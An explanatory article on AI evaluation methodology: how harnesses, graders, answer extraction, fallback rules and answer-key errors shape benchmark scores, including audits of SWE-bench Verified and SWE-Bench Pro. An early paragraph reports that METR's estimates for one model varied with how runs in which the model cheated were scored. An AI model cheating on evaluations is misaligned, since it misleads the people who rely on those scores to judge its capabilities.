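# How AI evaluation outputs become capability measurements: grading, scoring and construct validity

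## The steps between a model's output and a capability claim

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI system an input, records what it does and judges the result by some rule. A common form is the benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test data plus performance metrics that represent some task or ability and that researchers share to compare models.

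A benchmark run produces text, code and log files, but most readers see a percentage or a sentence such as "the model can fix real software bugs". Turning the files into such a claim takes a series of decisions, and different decisions can change the result for the same model behaviour. For example, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. From one set of runs, it produced estimates of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

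Developers, outside evaluators, regulators, forecasters and buyers all use such results. Developers report them when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes the safeguards the company built in response. Outside evaluators run their own tests, sometimes under conditions set by the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. In the European Union, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, benchmarks help regulators decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the AI Act. Forecasters use the scores of successive models to project future ones. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards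 and Technology (NIST), also includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists in the readership. Buyers who see only the final table have to trust the steps that produced it.

### The basic terms

Organisations use different words for the same parts of an evaluation, which causes some confusion. An *item* is a single question or task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, uses "task" for an item and "trial" for each attempt at it. The *harness* is the software that runs the model on the items. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that work in a loop, call tools such as a file editor and choose their own next step. For an agent, the harness includes the tools and the loop, so a score measures the model and that software together.

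The *transcript* is the full record of one run: the prompt, the model's output, its tool calls and the final state of the environment. The final state matters because, in Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A *grader* turns the transcript into a *verdict*, such as correct or incorrect. The grader may be a text-matching rule, a set of software tests, another language model or a person. A *metric* summarises many verdicts in one number, though researchers often also use the word for the grading rule.

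The *construct* is the ability that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its items are the word problems, and its grader checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the answer key. Evaluators see only the model's answers and infer its reasoning ability from them.

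### One coding task, from run to claim

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the coding benchmark *SWE-bench* from material on GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss their code. Users of a software project report bugs or request features there in "issues", and programmers respond with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code. Each SWE-bench item gives the model an issue and the project's code from before the fix. Many developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a human-curated subset of 500 items with cleaner problem statements and reliable tests.

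In an invented example, a user reports that a library's date-reading function crashes when it receives an empty string. The agent gets the report and the code, searches the files, edits the function and stops. Anyone who treats this run as evidence about the model assumes that the harness gave the model a fair chance. The harness can change the score considerably. In the original SWE-bench experiments, the models did not explore the code; a keyword search chose which files went into the prompt. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues that way, and 4.8% of the same issues, under the same tests, when the researchers gave it the files that the human programmer had edited.

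The harness extracts a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change, from the run. Nothing else the agent wrote affects the grade. This assumes that the patch captures the skill being measured, but a model may understand the bug and still garble the patch format. In the 2023 keyword-search results, only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code, and the rest counted as failures.

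The harness next applies the patch to a stored copy of the project, adds the human programmer's tests and runs all the tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the bug is gone. In the invented case, one of these might call the function with an empty string and check that it returns nothing. Other tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they must still pass, to catch a patch that fixes one thing but breaks another. The original benchmark has a median of 51 of these other tests per item.

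Grading a patch by running tests assumes that the tests accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one. SWE-bench ran the tests before and after the human programmer's change and kept an item only if at least one test went from fail to pass, which shows only that one particular solution passes. If the issue never mentioned what a function should do with an empty string, an agent might make it return a clear error message. The patch would fail if the tests expected something else, though it is hard to see what the agent did wrong.

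The verdict is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else, and an attempt with no valid patch all score 0. This scoring assumes that differences among failures do not matter. That assumption suits a maintainer deciding whether to merge a change better than it suits a researcher who wants to know how close the model came.

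The next step is an average. Writing vᵢ for the verdict on item i, the score on SWE-bench Verified is

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₀₀) / 500

so that each item is worth 0.2 percentage points and 400 successes make 80%. The formula gives every item the same weight, whatever its size. Across the original benchmark the human fixes changed 33 lines on average and 5,888 in the largest case.

Anyone who reads the average as a success rate for bugs in general also assumes that the items are a fair sample of such bugs. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and ended with 2,294 items, because each pull request had to resolve an issue, change the project's test files and install without errors. They chose popular projects partly because these tend to have better test coverage. This selection excluded bugs in neglected programs with no tests. Statistical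 methods can help with part of this gap, but they cannot supply kinds of bug that were never collected. In its report AI 800-3, for example, NIST models benchmark results to estimate a "generalized accuracy" beyond the benchmark's own items.

The 80% goes into a release table beside the scores of rival models and the developer's previous model. A reader who compares the columns assumes that the other models faced the same items under comparable conditions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, says that evaluators should always grade different models' outputs by the same criteria. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. Using identical prompts and using the best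 prompt found for each model are both defensible, but they measure different things. The scores alone don't show which approach the developer chose.

The last step is the capability claim itself, such as "the model can fix real software bugs". The bugs are real, but "fix" means that a patch passed a certain set of tests, "software" means a dozen Python projects at most, and "can" means four times in five. Anyone making this claim assumes that such a narrow result demonstrates the broader ability. The claim may well be true, but the score alone does not establish it, and benchmark builders often don't write down the argument that would. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes documentation that leaves the definition of the construct implicit and offers little item-level evidence for the intended interpretation of the score.

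### Reliability, accuracy and validity

People who call a benchmark result "reliable" may mean that repeated grading gives the same verdicts, that the verdicts are correct, or that correct verdicts measure the claimed ability. A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In grading, *reliability* is agreement between repeated gradings of the same transcript. Software tests run in a fixed environment usually give consistent grades. Language model graders can give different verdicts on the same answer, and experts disagree too. When two reviewers each classified the same 46 papers for Bean and colleagues, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Grading reliability does not cover changes in the model's own behaviour, such as succeeding at a task one day and failing it the next. "Reliability" can also mean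 how dependably an agent does its job. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) concerns this second kind of reliability.

*Grader accuracy* is whether the grader's verdict is right. Anthropic reports an accuracy fault from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out on a computer. A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. An agent that saved a working script elsewhere would fail. The tests would return the same wrong verdict on every run, so they would be reliable but inaccurate on that item. The International Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. This check assumes that the humans agree, which is why Anthropic wants tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

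Bean and colleagues define *construct validity* as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon that the benchmark targets. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. Suppose a model was trained on the date-reading bug and its published fix, and now reproduces the fix from memory. The patch is correct, the tests pass and the verdict of 1 is accurate, but this result is almost no evidence that the model can repair a bug nobody has repaired before.

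Accuracy and validity are sometimes hard to separate, because no one can say whether a grader was right until someone decides what the item is meant to measure. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, handled a flight-booking item by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the item as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The failing grade is correct if the item is meant to measure whether a model carries out the procedure the item's author had in mind, but wrong if it is meant to measure whether the model gets the customer a good result.

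Reliability, accuracy and validity also differ in how much they cost to check, which probably explains some of the confusion. Reliability is the cheapest because it requires only a second grading, with no knowledge of the correct verdict. Checking accuracy requires trusted verdicts, and checking validity requires evidence about the ability beyond the score itself. An evaluator with little money can therefore report high agreement between graders without checking accuracy or validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation practice, and treats the problem as compounding across the stages of an automated pipeline.

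### Capability and propensity

The agent might also have scored 0 on the date-reading item because it did something else, even though it could have fixed the bug. Evaluators therefore distinguish a model's *capability*, which is what it can do, from its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. Capability here means performance under good *elicitation*, which is evaluators' effort to get the model's best work through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget.

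Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance always increases with ability, and it is one half when θ equals b.

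More of a propensity may not. The authors offer an item with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too averse to risk takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, and both miss the best choice, though the arithmetic is within easy reach of either. So for propensities the authors multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit b₁ and one falling past an upper limit b₂:

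P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A is a scaling factor that raises the curve's peak to 1. Success is likely only between the limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

A genuine success shows that the model could do that item at least once, but a failure shows much less, because the model may have lacked the skill, refused, or followed some habit that got in the way. The claim that a model cannot do something is therefore harder to support than the claim that it can, and depends heavily on the quality of the elicitation.

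Evaluators also need to handle capability and propensity tests differently. To find the upper limit of a capability, they may rewrite prompts until the model stops refusing, but the same rewriting would ruin a measurement of how often the model refuses in ordinary use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has providers examine both capabilities and propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

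It is unclear how much propensities contribute to ordinary benchmark scores. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models towards one tendency or its opposite, and found that capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. They deliberately made their propensity items easy so that models would seldom fail for lack of skill. Lack of skill may cause far more of the failures on items as hard as SWE-bench issues.

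## Reading the answer and comparing it with the key

Many benchmarks use questions with a known answer, such as a letter or a number. The grader finds the model's answer and compares it with the answer key, but it can credit an answer the model never gave. MMAD, a benchmark of industrial inspection, includes questions about whether a part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, describe a model that replied "The object is a nail", which doesn't answer the question. MMAD's own grader marked this correct. It found neither option in the reply, so it chose the one with the closest spelling, "Yes", which matched the answer key.

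This kind of grader is the last step in a short pipeline. The harness first lets the model write until it stops or reaches a *generation limit*, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Extraction* then finds the final answer in the text, often with a regular expression, a search pattern such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. If extraction finds nothing, a *fallback rule* determines what happens. *Normalisation* puts equivalent answers into one form, so that "2.00" and "2" count as the same number. The grader then compares the answer with the key.

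### Stopping the model too early

The generation limit is the simplest of these settings. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, varying only the limit. The book is self-published, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

| Generation limit (tokens) | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
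|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A solution to a GSM8K problem usually takes several lines of working, with the answer at the end. Eight tokens are too few for this, and 0.08% is a single question out of 1,319. The 256-token row is more worrying because 51.55% is a believable score for a small model, and only the share of responses that hit the limit shows that responses were cut off. In a further run, Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Seven answers changed and accuracy did not improve, since the average response was only about 290 tokens long. An evaluator can find a suitable limit by raising it until few responses reach it and the score stops rising.

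That limit will be too low for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The same Qwen model, with its thinking mode on, used all of a 256-token allowance for reasoning, wrote no final answer and scored 8.4%.

Much stronger models can fail in the same way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark, SecEval, allowed five tokens per answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was run through Microsoft's Azure service, which requires a limit of at least 16, so every request returned an error message. The grader searched the error messages for answer letters, and a few matched the key by chance, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

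A *stop sequence*, a string of characters that ends generation, can also cut a response short. RedSage-Bench used a newline as its stop sequence. Qwen3.6 produced a newline in its reasoning before it reached any answer, so the harness recorded an empty response. Qwen3.6's score rose by 85.9 percentage points when the auditors removed the stop sequence, allowed responses long enough for the model to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before extracting the answer.

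An evaluator who saw a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 would look for a bug. They would be much less likely to suspect a problem if a limit cut off one response in twenty, though that could easily determine which of two close models scores higher.

### Finding the answer and matching it

Even when a response is complete, the grader has to choose which part to read as the answer. For example, a model might write "16 − 7 = 9 eggs, so she earns $18 a day," where 18 is the correct answer. A rule that takes the number after the equals sign returns 9, and a rule that takes the last number returns 18. If the model adds that this makes $126 a week, the last-number rule returns 126, which is also wrong.

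Verma measured the effect by saving one set of GSM8K responses and scoring it three ways. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after four hash signs, GSM8K's own answer marker, gave 87.87%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

The 87.87% differs from the 92.04% in the table above, which Verma calls "strict" accuracy, even though both figures came from the same model, questions and 512-token limit. The chapters on the two experiments do not explain the difference. It may come from the prompt, or "strict" may not mean the same thing in both places. If so, it is a small example of the reporting problem that Verma warns about in the book.

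A grader can also find the right text but fail to match it with the key. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, then compared text-matching graders' verdicts with labels from a language model. Human annotators agreed with those labels 97.5% of the time.

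The text-matching grader lowered Llama-3 70B's score on mathematics problems by 30.4 points, and 29.0 of those points came from responses in which the grader could not find an answer. Gemma-3 27B's score fell by almost as much, 28.7 points, on questions about a given passage, but there the grader did find the answers. It compared them with the key by word overlap, which gave wordy answers low scores. If the key is "Paris" and the model writes "the city of Paris, in northern France", most of the words don't match. An evaluator who checked only for missing answers would have missed this problem in Gemma's results.

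Some of these rules depend on small details. Hasan and Lwowski found that the grader for ScienceQA, a set of science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." The grader could not read 507 responses from Llama-3.2-11B, a small model that handles images as well as text, and 460 of them contained an answer in the form with parentheses. Accepting both forms, and marking the remaining unreadable responses wrong, raised the model's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

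Normalisation may require expert knowledge. APT28 and Fancy Bear are two names for one hacking group, so a grader that compares spelling will reject one name when the key uses the other, unless it has a list of aliases. Berriche and colleagues found that one version of the scoring for CTI-Bench, a threat intelligence benchmark, accepts such aliases but also gives credit for naming a related group, which is more generous than most readers would expect of an accuracy score.

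### When the grader finds no answer

The grade in the nail example came from a fallback rule. Hasan and Lwowski read the released scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks that combine images with questions, and found four ways of handling a response with no readable answer option.

| Fallback rule | What the grader does | Verdict on "The object is a nail." | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest option | Picks the option with the most similar spelling, however poor the match | Correct | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA |
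| Random option | Picks any option by chance | Correct half the time | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Default class | Always picks the same label, here "yes" | Correct | POPE |
| Abstention | Picks nothing and marks the response wrong | Wrong | MathVision |

The eighth benchmark, MathVista, has a language model extract the answer first and uses the closest option only if that fails. None of the benchmarks' papers reported how much of a model's accuracy came from the fallback.

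To measure the effect of the fallback rule, which applies when a response has no clear letter, one study ran five open models, each small enough for a single 16 GB graphics card, and stored every response. It graded the same responses under different fallback rules, otherwise using each benchmark's own code, so any difference in score came from the grading alone. On MMAD, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under the closest-option rule and 44.4% under abstention, while Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. The other three models replied with a clear letter every time, so their scores did not change.

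Pixtral failed to give a letter on 29% of the questions and Llama on 37%, although MMAD's prompt required one. Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." Raising the generation limit from 16 to 64 tokens did not help much, and the gap between the two rules stayed above 17 points for both models.

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of scale. If a share u of responses is unreadable and the grader guesses at random among k options, then on average

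points gained over abstention = u / k

With u at 29%, random guessing would add about 7 points on four-option questions and about 15 on yes-or-no questions. The closest-option rule added 21 points for Pixtral because it turned most of the rambling replies into whichever option was more often correct. This is why the largest effect appeared on one of the simplest question formats. On the other benchmarks, the rule usually added between 1 and 5 points, with larger effects for the models that rambled most.

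These gaps show that the rules disagree, but not which of them is right. To find out, human readers went through 130 MMAD responses without seeing the key or any grader's verdict and recorded which option the model had chosen, if any. Two readers agreed on 38 of the 40 responses they both labelled. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of the 110 responses with no readable letter, yet the closest-option rule marked 72% of them correct. The abstention rule marked all 110 wrong, although in 17% of them the model had stated the right answer in words, such as a plain "No."

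Both rules made errors, but on MMAD abstention came much closer to what the models had said. The grader for PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, runs the closest-option comparison on every response, even when it has already found a clear letter. For Llama, this replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 153 of 600 questions. The same kind of rule added 22 points to Llama's score on one benchmark and helped to remove 19 on another, so no single correction would fix both scores.

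These results may not hold for every leaderboard, because the five models tested are small and do not include the leading commercial ones, which probably answer in the required format far more often. Changing only the fallback also did not reliably change which model came first. Rankings moved more when Berriche and colleagues also standardised prompts, generation settings and extraction. Nine of their ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

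Better formatting does not entirely remove the problem. Of the thirteen released versions of MMAD's scoring script, eleven keep the last option letter in a response and two keep the first. The choice made no difference for models that replied with a single letter. But Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which repeats the list of options in its reasoning before it answers, scored 78.4% under one rule and 68.9% under the other, with no unreadable responses.

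### Scoring by likelihood

Some evaluators avoid extraction by not reading a written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the harness can give it the question and look up the probabilities of the option letters. The grader takes the most probable letter as the model's answer:

chosen option = the letter L with the highest P(L | prompt)

This always yields an option, so the harness needs no extraction step or fallback. But it assumes the model would put its answer letter exactly where the harness checks.

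Verma tested that assumption on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers without examples and 75.2% when it first saw five example questions. Likelihood scoring with a plain prompt and five examples gave 75.8%. Likelihood scoring with a *chat template*, which wraps the question in the markers of a conversation, gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

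The model still had its general knowledge, but in a conversation it probably tends to begin its reply with something other than a bare letter, so the four probabilities the harness compared meant little at that point. The gap between written answers and likelihood scoring with a chat template was 56 points for Qwen, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. An evaluator who had checked the method only on Mistral would have had little reason to distrust it.

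Models may also favour one letter regardless of the question. On the medical benchmark OmniMedVQA, Hasan and Lwowski found that Llama's most probable letter was "A" on 459 of 600 questions, though "A" was correct only 29% of the time. Llama scored 40.3% with likelihood scoring and 56.5% with the crude closest-option rule.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a comparison between models. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues scored Gemma-4 at 45.7% from its written answers and 86.6% by likelihood, and Qwen3.6 at 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen's lead of about 40 points on written answers becomes a deficit of about 27 points when the models are scored by likelihood. Written answers are closer to how people use these models, so they seem the better basis for a claim about use, provided that answer extraction works.

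### Dropping unreadable answers from the total

A grader that cannot read an answer can also leave the question out altogether. CTI-Bench does this in a task that asks models to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct:

correct answers / readable answers = 2 / 2 = 100%

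correct answers / all questions = 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

The released scoring code produced the 100%. When the auditors reran the task with standard settings and used a language model to extract the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The 0.2% was therefore also a poor estimate, though a reader would have noticed the error.

This example is extreme, but the practice also affected most of the models on AthenaBench, which drops unreadable answers from a task in which models rate the severity of vulnerabilities. When the auditors kept those answers and gave them the worst possible score, nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9.

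Leaving out unreadable answers can bias the average score, because those answers may well not be a random sample. A model may ramble more on hard questions, in which case the remaining questions are easier and the average is too high. Leaving out failed agent runs can cause the same problem. Printing the number of readable answers beside the percentage would at least warn the reader.

### Errors in the key

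Comparing answers with a key assumes that the key is right. FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is designed to avoid most problems with extracting answers. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the model must submit a short program that returns the answer. Once it has used 660,000 tokens of a hard limit of one million, it must submit in its next message. A model that submits nothing scores zero.

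Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many were still faulty. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar.

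That pattern is roughly what one would expect. Suppose that a share w of the keys is wrong, that a model truly solves a share p of the problems, and that the errors fall on easy and hard problems alike. Leaving aside lucky matches with a wrong key,

measured score ≈ p(1 − w)

If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 90% of the problems scores 81% and a model that solves 20% scores 18%. The ranking is the same, but the stronger model loses 9 points and the weaker one loses 2. Wrong keys therefore matter most as models approach the top of a benchmark, when an evaluator may mistake the cap that wrong keys put on scores for a limit of the models. Epoch's 42% is not a value of w, because a problem can contain an error and still have a correct key.

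The kind of error also determines the repair. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found faults in two of its hardest problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers it had stored. The other was in the problem statement, so the models had answered the wrong question, and Epoch ran the problem again for every model that had scored above 10% on that tier.

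Finding such errors takes a lot of work, and one way to reduce it is to look for questions on which most models disagree with the key. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions this way, then used an automated checker that searched for evidence to examine 998 of them. The checker confirmed 238 errors in the key and rejected 653 flags as false alarms. Disagreement is useful for deciding what to check, but an evaluator who adopted the majority answer would have introduced more errors than they removed. The method also misses any question on which the models make the same mistake as the key.

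### Whether a format failure is a real failure

A benchmark designer might defend the strict graders because people want models to follow instructions, and a model that writes a paragraph when asked for a letter has not done so. A reply in the wrong form may also break a program that receives it, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that formatting is an important ability in its own right. Pixtral gave no letter on 29% of the MMAD questions, and this was a real failure because the instruction was plain.

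The defence supports abstention, which withholds credit from a model that ignores the instruction, but not the closest-option rule, which gave Pixtral 21 points for ignoring the instruction. It also doesn't apply when the harness caused the failure. GPT-5.4, for example, never received SecEval's instructions. CyberMetric, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, included a literal placeholder in its answer template. Gemma-4 copied it into its replies, and three other models also failed to answer properly. All four gave valid responses once the auditors removed the placeholder.

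The defence also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was designed to test format compliance. If a benchmark is supposed to measure knowledge of cybersecurity, a model that knows the answer but puts it in the wrong place loses marks for something else. Llama-3 70B failed to follow the answer format on more than 60% of mathematics problems. That is worth knowing, but a single accuracy figure would lead most readers to conclude that the model was bad at mathematics.

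Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unreadable responses beside the accuracy, along with the score under at least two fallback rules. A buyer whose software needs a strict format can then check the share of unreadable responses, while a researcher interested in mathematics can look at the scores. Better extraction also reduces the error that a fallback rule introduces. On MathVista, the closest-option rule added a spurious 10 points when applied to raw responses, but only 0.9 points after a language model had extracted the answers.

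## Grading by tests and environment checks

An answer key works when a question has one right answer. But a software bug may have many correct fixes, and an agent may book the same flight through different steps, so graders for these tasks usually run checks on the result instead. For code, the grader runs tests. For an agent that works in a database, a file system or a website, the grader compares the final state with the state that a successful run should leave behind.

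Because SWE-bench requires a patch to pass every test, a single bad test can decide the verdict. Suppose an item has 52 tests, and each has one chance in a thousand of failing a correct patch for some irrelevant reason. If those chances are independent,

chance that a correct patch fails = 1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5%

A state check works similarly. If a customer asks an agent to move a flight to Tuesday, the grader can compare the reservations in the database with a stored copy of the correct ones. The agent's choice of tools doesn't matter. A careful check also confirms that the agent didn't change other customers' reservations.

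### How one test can make both kinds of error

In a hypothetical example, an online shop stores prices in cents, and a user reports that the checkout page shows "1999" instead of "$19.99". A programmer fixes this by writing a function called `format_price` and a test that imports it and checks that it turns 1999 into "$19.99". The user's report doesn't include a function name.

One agent writes a correct function, names it `price_to_text` and uses it on the checkout page. The page now works, but the test crashes because it cannot find `format_price`, so the patch scores 0. This is a *false negative*, a correct answer graded as wrong.

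Another agent happens to choose the name `format_price`. Its function divides the price by 100 and puts a dollar sign in front, which in Python turns 1999 into "$19.99". The test passes and the patch scores 1. But the function turns 500 into "$5.0" instead of "$5.00", so the score is a *false positive*, a wrong answer graded as correct.

The benchmark's builders could fix the first error by adding the function name to the task description, and the second by testing more prices. But each added test could also check for something the description left out, such as a comma in "$1,000.00".

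### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

An error much like the first occurred with pylint, a program that checks Python code. An issue asked for one of pylint's tools to read type hints when drawing diagrams. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so many valid solutions fail with an import error.

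OpenAI had already tried to remove such items. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 items from the original benchmark, three to each item. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped every item in which at least one developer saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and chose the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

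This screening still missed many faulty items. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 items, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 items to have serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't state, as in pylint. In another 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description omitted. For example, one pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in the same function. The benchmark item describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail. A further 5.1% of items had other faults.

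It would be easy to take 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark that is faulty, but OpenAI deliberately picked items that a model often failed. The calculation for the full set is

flawed items found = 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

share of the benchmark = 82 / 500 ≈ 16%

This is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 items. Few of those items probably have tests that reject most correct fixes, because o3 solved them consistently. But many could have tests that accept wrong fixes, which an audit of failures would not find.

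The 16% is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain (2025) estimated earlier for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They found 85 items that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved items gave about 6% of the benchmark, and including items that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

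Much of the gap arises because reviewers found fault 59% of the time in OpenAI's sample and 35% in Epoch's. The samples differed, and the reviewers may also have disagreed about what a competent programmer should work out from the surrounding code. Brand and Denain thought their standard was strict. Epoch has since become more critical of the benchmark, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

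If all 82 items were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which would have left at most 2.7 percentage points for improvement. But this limit is not firm, since OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items OpenAI had considered almost impossible, apparently with help from information about the projects retained from training.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

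OpenAI's February post recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer tasks also come from the history of real software projects. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, coding agents investigated each task with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither figure includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

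| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt does not give | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests check | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass | Too high |

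The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary in which the task description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and don't expect anyone to use them to judge a different solution to the same problem.

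The 30% figure seems to conflict with another in the same post. The best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy, but its figures allow a rough reconstruction.

A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right that 482 tasks are sound, the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. That minimum falls to 56 if the agent review's count of 531 sound tasks is right.

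Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier. Low coverage was the label the engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agent review put it at 4.1% (about 30). A model that passed all of these tasks would still need at least 36 more passes by the engineers' figures, or 26 by the agent review's, on tasks whose faults should have made them harder.

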